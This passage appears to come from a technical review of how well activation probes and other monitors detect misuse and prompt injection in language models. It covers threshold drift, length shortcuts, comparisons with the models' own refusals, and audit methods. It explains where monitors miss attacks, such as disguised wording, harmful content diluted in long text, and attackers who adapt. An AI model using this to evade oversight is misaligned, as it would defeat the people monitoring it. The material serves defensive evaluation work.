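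The improvement is in ranking, which a new threshold could not change. A trained probe might gain less, because it does not compare prompts with stored examples. The longest input had 6,459 tokens, and the prompts were also a weak test of dilution. Ronchetti found that their first, middle and last 256-token pieces were about equally informative, so the harmful content was not confined to one short passage. On the different task of detecting answers that a source document does not support, the separate set raised the AUROC on long inputs only from 0.556 to 0.607.

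### Thresholds on new data and new models

Thresholds can also fail on short prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Its harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with its harmful ones. He then tested the probes on OR-Bench prompts, which other researchers had written and labelled.

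A threshold that missed 10% of the harmful XSTest prompts missed 66% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, depending on the model. Part of the failure was calibration, because the harmful OR-Bench prompts had lower scores overall. The ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench.

At their default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary requests would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on a service for security researchers or toxicologists.

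Updating the language model can have a similar effect. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to versions of the four models further trained on another model's reasoning. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by at most 0.042, but the share of alarming-sounding harmless prompts that the probes flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. A developer who checked only AUROC, which measures how well the probes rank prompts, would have kept the old threshold and raised many more false alarms.

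*When Do Model Internals Help?* measures the same kind of drift on complete answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. With thresholds set to flag 1% of safe answers in the calibration data, the four probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8% of safe answers in the test data. With thresholds set for 5%, they flagged 10.4% to 19.0%. Two text classifiers stayed closer to their targets, flagging 0.2% and 2.1% at the 1% setting, and 5.6% and 6.2% at the 5% setting. The rolling probe caught 92.8% of harmful answers at the nominal 1% setting, but it also flagged 6.8% of safe ones.

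### Length and position as shortcuts

A probe can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. If the attacks in a data set are usually longer than the harmless prompts, the probe may learn to detect length rather than misuse. A test set split from the same data will not reveal this, because it has the same pattern.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in probes that detect prompt injections, which are planted instructions like those in the AgentDojo benchmark. The usual tests on AgentDojo compare the moment just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the retrieved text longer.

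To measure how well position and text length alone identify attacks, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. Without using the model's activations or the words themselves, it reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. When they compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection, position no longer helped and AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

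The probes also picked up part of the injection. A standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins, compared with 0.99 in the usual test. But at the default threshold, it flagged most clean twins and nearly all "look-alikes", which are harmless notices formatted like an attack.

Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives, which resemble the attacks except for the injected request. They also added attacks without the special formatting. The table gives medians over six open models, for applications that appeared in training and for new ones.

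| Result at the default threshold | Standard, seen | Matched, seen | Standard, new | Matched, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting caught | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The probes with matched negatives also used a different training method, but probes trained with that method on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new examples. The choice of clean examples also mattered. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45%.

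In new applications, the probe with fewer false alarms also missed more attacks at the default threshold. Scores were lower overall in those applications, so this is partly another calibration problem. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal retrieved text in the training applications, that probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold using the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught more, 87% against 74%. They explain that this threshold was high enough to keep even the standard probe from flagging most clean twins, so the shortcut caused little harm.

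Prompt injection is a different problem from misuse by the user, but prompt length can be just as misleading in a misuse data set. Suppose a developer collects attacks averaging 500 tokens and harmless prompts averaging 5,000. A probe could separate them well by flagging short prompts, then miss attacks hidden in long documents. The developer could find this problem within minutes by training a classifier on prompt length alone. The long prompts that Kramár and colleagues built are less prone to it because the attacks and the harmless prompts are about equally long.

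### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

A monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more requests of every kind, so comparing miss rates is fair only at the same false-alarm rate. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether classifiers that read activations detect more harmful requests than the model's own refusals do. They used 15 open models, 38 ways of reading activations and 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 of them harmful. For each model, they set every classifier's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused.

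The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32.1% of the harmful ones. A linear probe on the last token of the request caught 31.5% of the harmful ones, and a classifier trained on the same examples, but using text embeddings instead of activations, caught 32.7%. The activation classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on requests similar to the training data, but the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.809 on the reworded requests, and the size of this drop could not be predicted from the near-perfect result.

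Some classifiers did better when they used the last token before the model's answer. One that compared a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests caught 44%. But its scores closely followed each model's own decision to refuse, so it is a poor independent check on that decision. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and let h_ref and h_ans be the shares that the classifier catches among refused and answered harmful requests. Its gain over refusal is

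gain = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref)

With the median values, the classifier gains 0.68 × 0.18, or 12 percentage points, from requests that the model answered, and loses 0.32 × 0.06, or 2 points, from requests that the model refused. But many of the "answered" requests did not receive real help. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, and their check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered found that only 13 of the answers gave harmful help. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from recognising refusals that the phrase search missed.

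The formula also shows that a monitor that performs only as well as refusal could still be useful. If the linear probe caught harmful requests independently of whether the model refused them, the two together would stop about 53% of harmful requests, with false alarms on at most 9% of harmless ones. A provider mainly needs to know h_ans, because the model has already stopped the requests it refuses.

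The choice of harmless requests also affected this comparison. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the models refused. At that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4% of them.

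All 38 classifiers in the study used a single token, so the study does not show whether mean, attention or rolling attention probes can outperform refusal. Each threshold depended on about 24 flagged harmless requests, and the reworded requests were deliberately difficult.

### Requests that hide their purpose

Attackers choose their wording to avoid detection, so a test on plainly worded attacks can understate the live miss rate. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on short attacks with both plainly worded and disguised requests. The rolling attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of the plainly worded attacks. When the requests were disguised, the probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%.

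The percentages are consistent with a set of 431 requests, of which the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects the classifiers' different thresholds, since Flash also flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.71% for the probe. The EMA probe missed only 14.15% of the disguised requests but again raised many more false alarms. At the stricter thresholds used in the earlier version of the study, the rolling attention probe missed 69.61% of them.

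The miss rates may also be too low. Kramár and colleagues count a disguised attack as successful only if it passes the monitor and gets a harmful answer from Gemini. If the published rates use this definition, they leave out requests that the monitor cleared but Gemini refused.

On another test set, which used publicly known disguises, the order was reversed, with the rolling attention probe missing 2.41% and Flash missing 8.74%. The mean probe missed 70.48%. A low miss rate on one set of disguises therefore may not carry over to another, and an attacker can look for the kind that works. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

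### Why nobody knows the live miss rate

Reviewers can check the flagged requests to count the attacks a classifier caught. The attacks it missed are among the unflagged requests, which hardly anyone checks because there are so many and nearly all are harmless.

The obvious solution is to check a random sample. Take the earlier example of 10 million requests, in which the good probe caught 97 of the 100 harmful ones and missed 3. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged requests would find, on average,

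10,000 × 3 / 10,000,000 = 0.003

missed cases. It would find none 99.7% of the time. With the bad probe, which missed 88, the same audit would still find none about 92% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the good probe's three misses, reviewers would have to check about 6.3 million requests.

An audit that finds no harmful requests also rules out very little. If it checks 10,000 requests, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 missed requests in 10 million. Since the probe caught 97, the FNR could be anywhere from 0% to 97%.

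Reviewers who mislabel harmless requests as harmful also inflate the estimate of missed attacks. If they mislabel one harmless request in 1,000, an audit of about 10,000 requests will show about ten misses. Scaled up to all traffic, that gives an estimate of 10,000 missed attacks when the true number is three.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on unflagged requests with high scores. To estimate the total, they must give each harmful request they find a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that it would be included in the sample:

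estimated M = sum of 1/π over the harmful requests found

Suppose two of the good probe's three misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. Reviewers check all 10,000, so each miss found there counts once. They also check a random 10,000 of the remaining 9.98 million, so each miss found there counts as 998. In 999 audits out of 1,000, they find only the two high-scoring misses and estimate that M is 2. In the other audit, they also find the third and estimate that M is 1,000. The estimates average 3 over many audits, which is correct, but no single audit produces an estimate of 3.

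This kind of sampling works well for near misses and can show whether lowering the threshold slightly would catch more attacks. It provides almost no information about attacks with low scores, including those hidden by dilution.

To help find missed cases, a provider whose verdicts depend on an average score could also calculate the score of the highest-scoring 10-token window in each long prompt and send the prompts with the highest window scores to reviewers. This adds little computation because the activations are available while the model processes the prompt. Sampling long prompts separately also prevents the far more numerous short ones from crowding them out of the review sample.

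A second monitor also gives a rough estimate of the probe's false negative rate. If reviewers confirm 80 harmful requests among the second monitor's flags, and the probe flagged 76 of them, the estimated rate is 4/80, or 5%. This estimate is accurate only if the second monitor is as good at finding attacks the probe misses as it is at finding attacks the probe catches. If long harmless text hides the same attacks from both monitors, the estimate is too low. A monitor that relies on the model's refusals would likewise tend to miss attacks that the model answers.

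### Planting known attacks

A provider can also send known attacks through the live system and count how many it flags. Because the provider already knows these requests are harmful, it does not have to search for rare cases. If it sends 300 attacks of one kind and the system flags them all, the true miss rate for that kind of attack is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

Planted attacks test the deployment as well as the classifier, so they can reveal a threshold that nobody updated after a new model release or a server on which the probe is not running. In Anthropic's contractor chats, where a setting disabled both blocking and logging, planted attacks would have shown a miss rate of 100%.

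For long contexts, the provider can hide the same requests in harmless text at several lengths and positions to find where the miss rate begins to rise. Real attacks are too rare for this measurement. Each combination of length and position needs its own sample, so testing three lengths and three positions with 300 attacks each takes 2,700 planted prompts, and the longest would use a lot of computation.

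The estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. The overall miss rate depends on how often attackers use each kind:

FNR = q₁ × FNR₁ + q₂ × FNR₂ + …

where q₁ is the share of attacks of the first kind and FNR₁ is the miss rate for that kind. The provider chooses the mix of planted attacks, but attackers choose the real one and can change it when the system starts blocking them. With the rolling attention probe's rates on short requests, the FNR is 8.58% if every attack is plainly worded, 25.5% if half are disguised and 42.46% if all are. If reviewers confirm 97 caught attacks, the corresponding numbers of missed attacks are about 9, 33 and 72.
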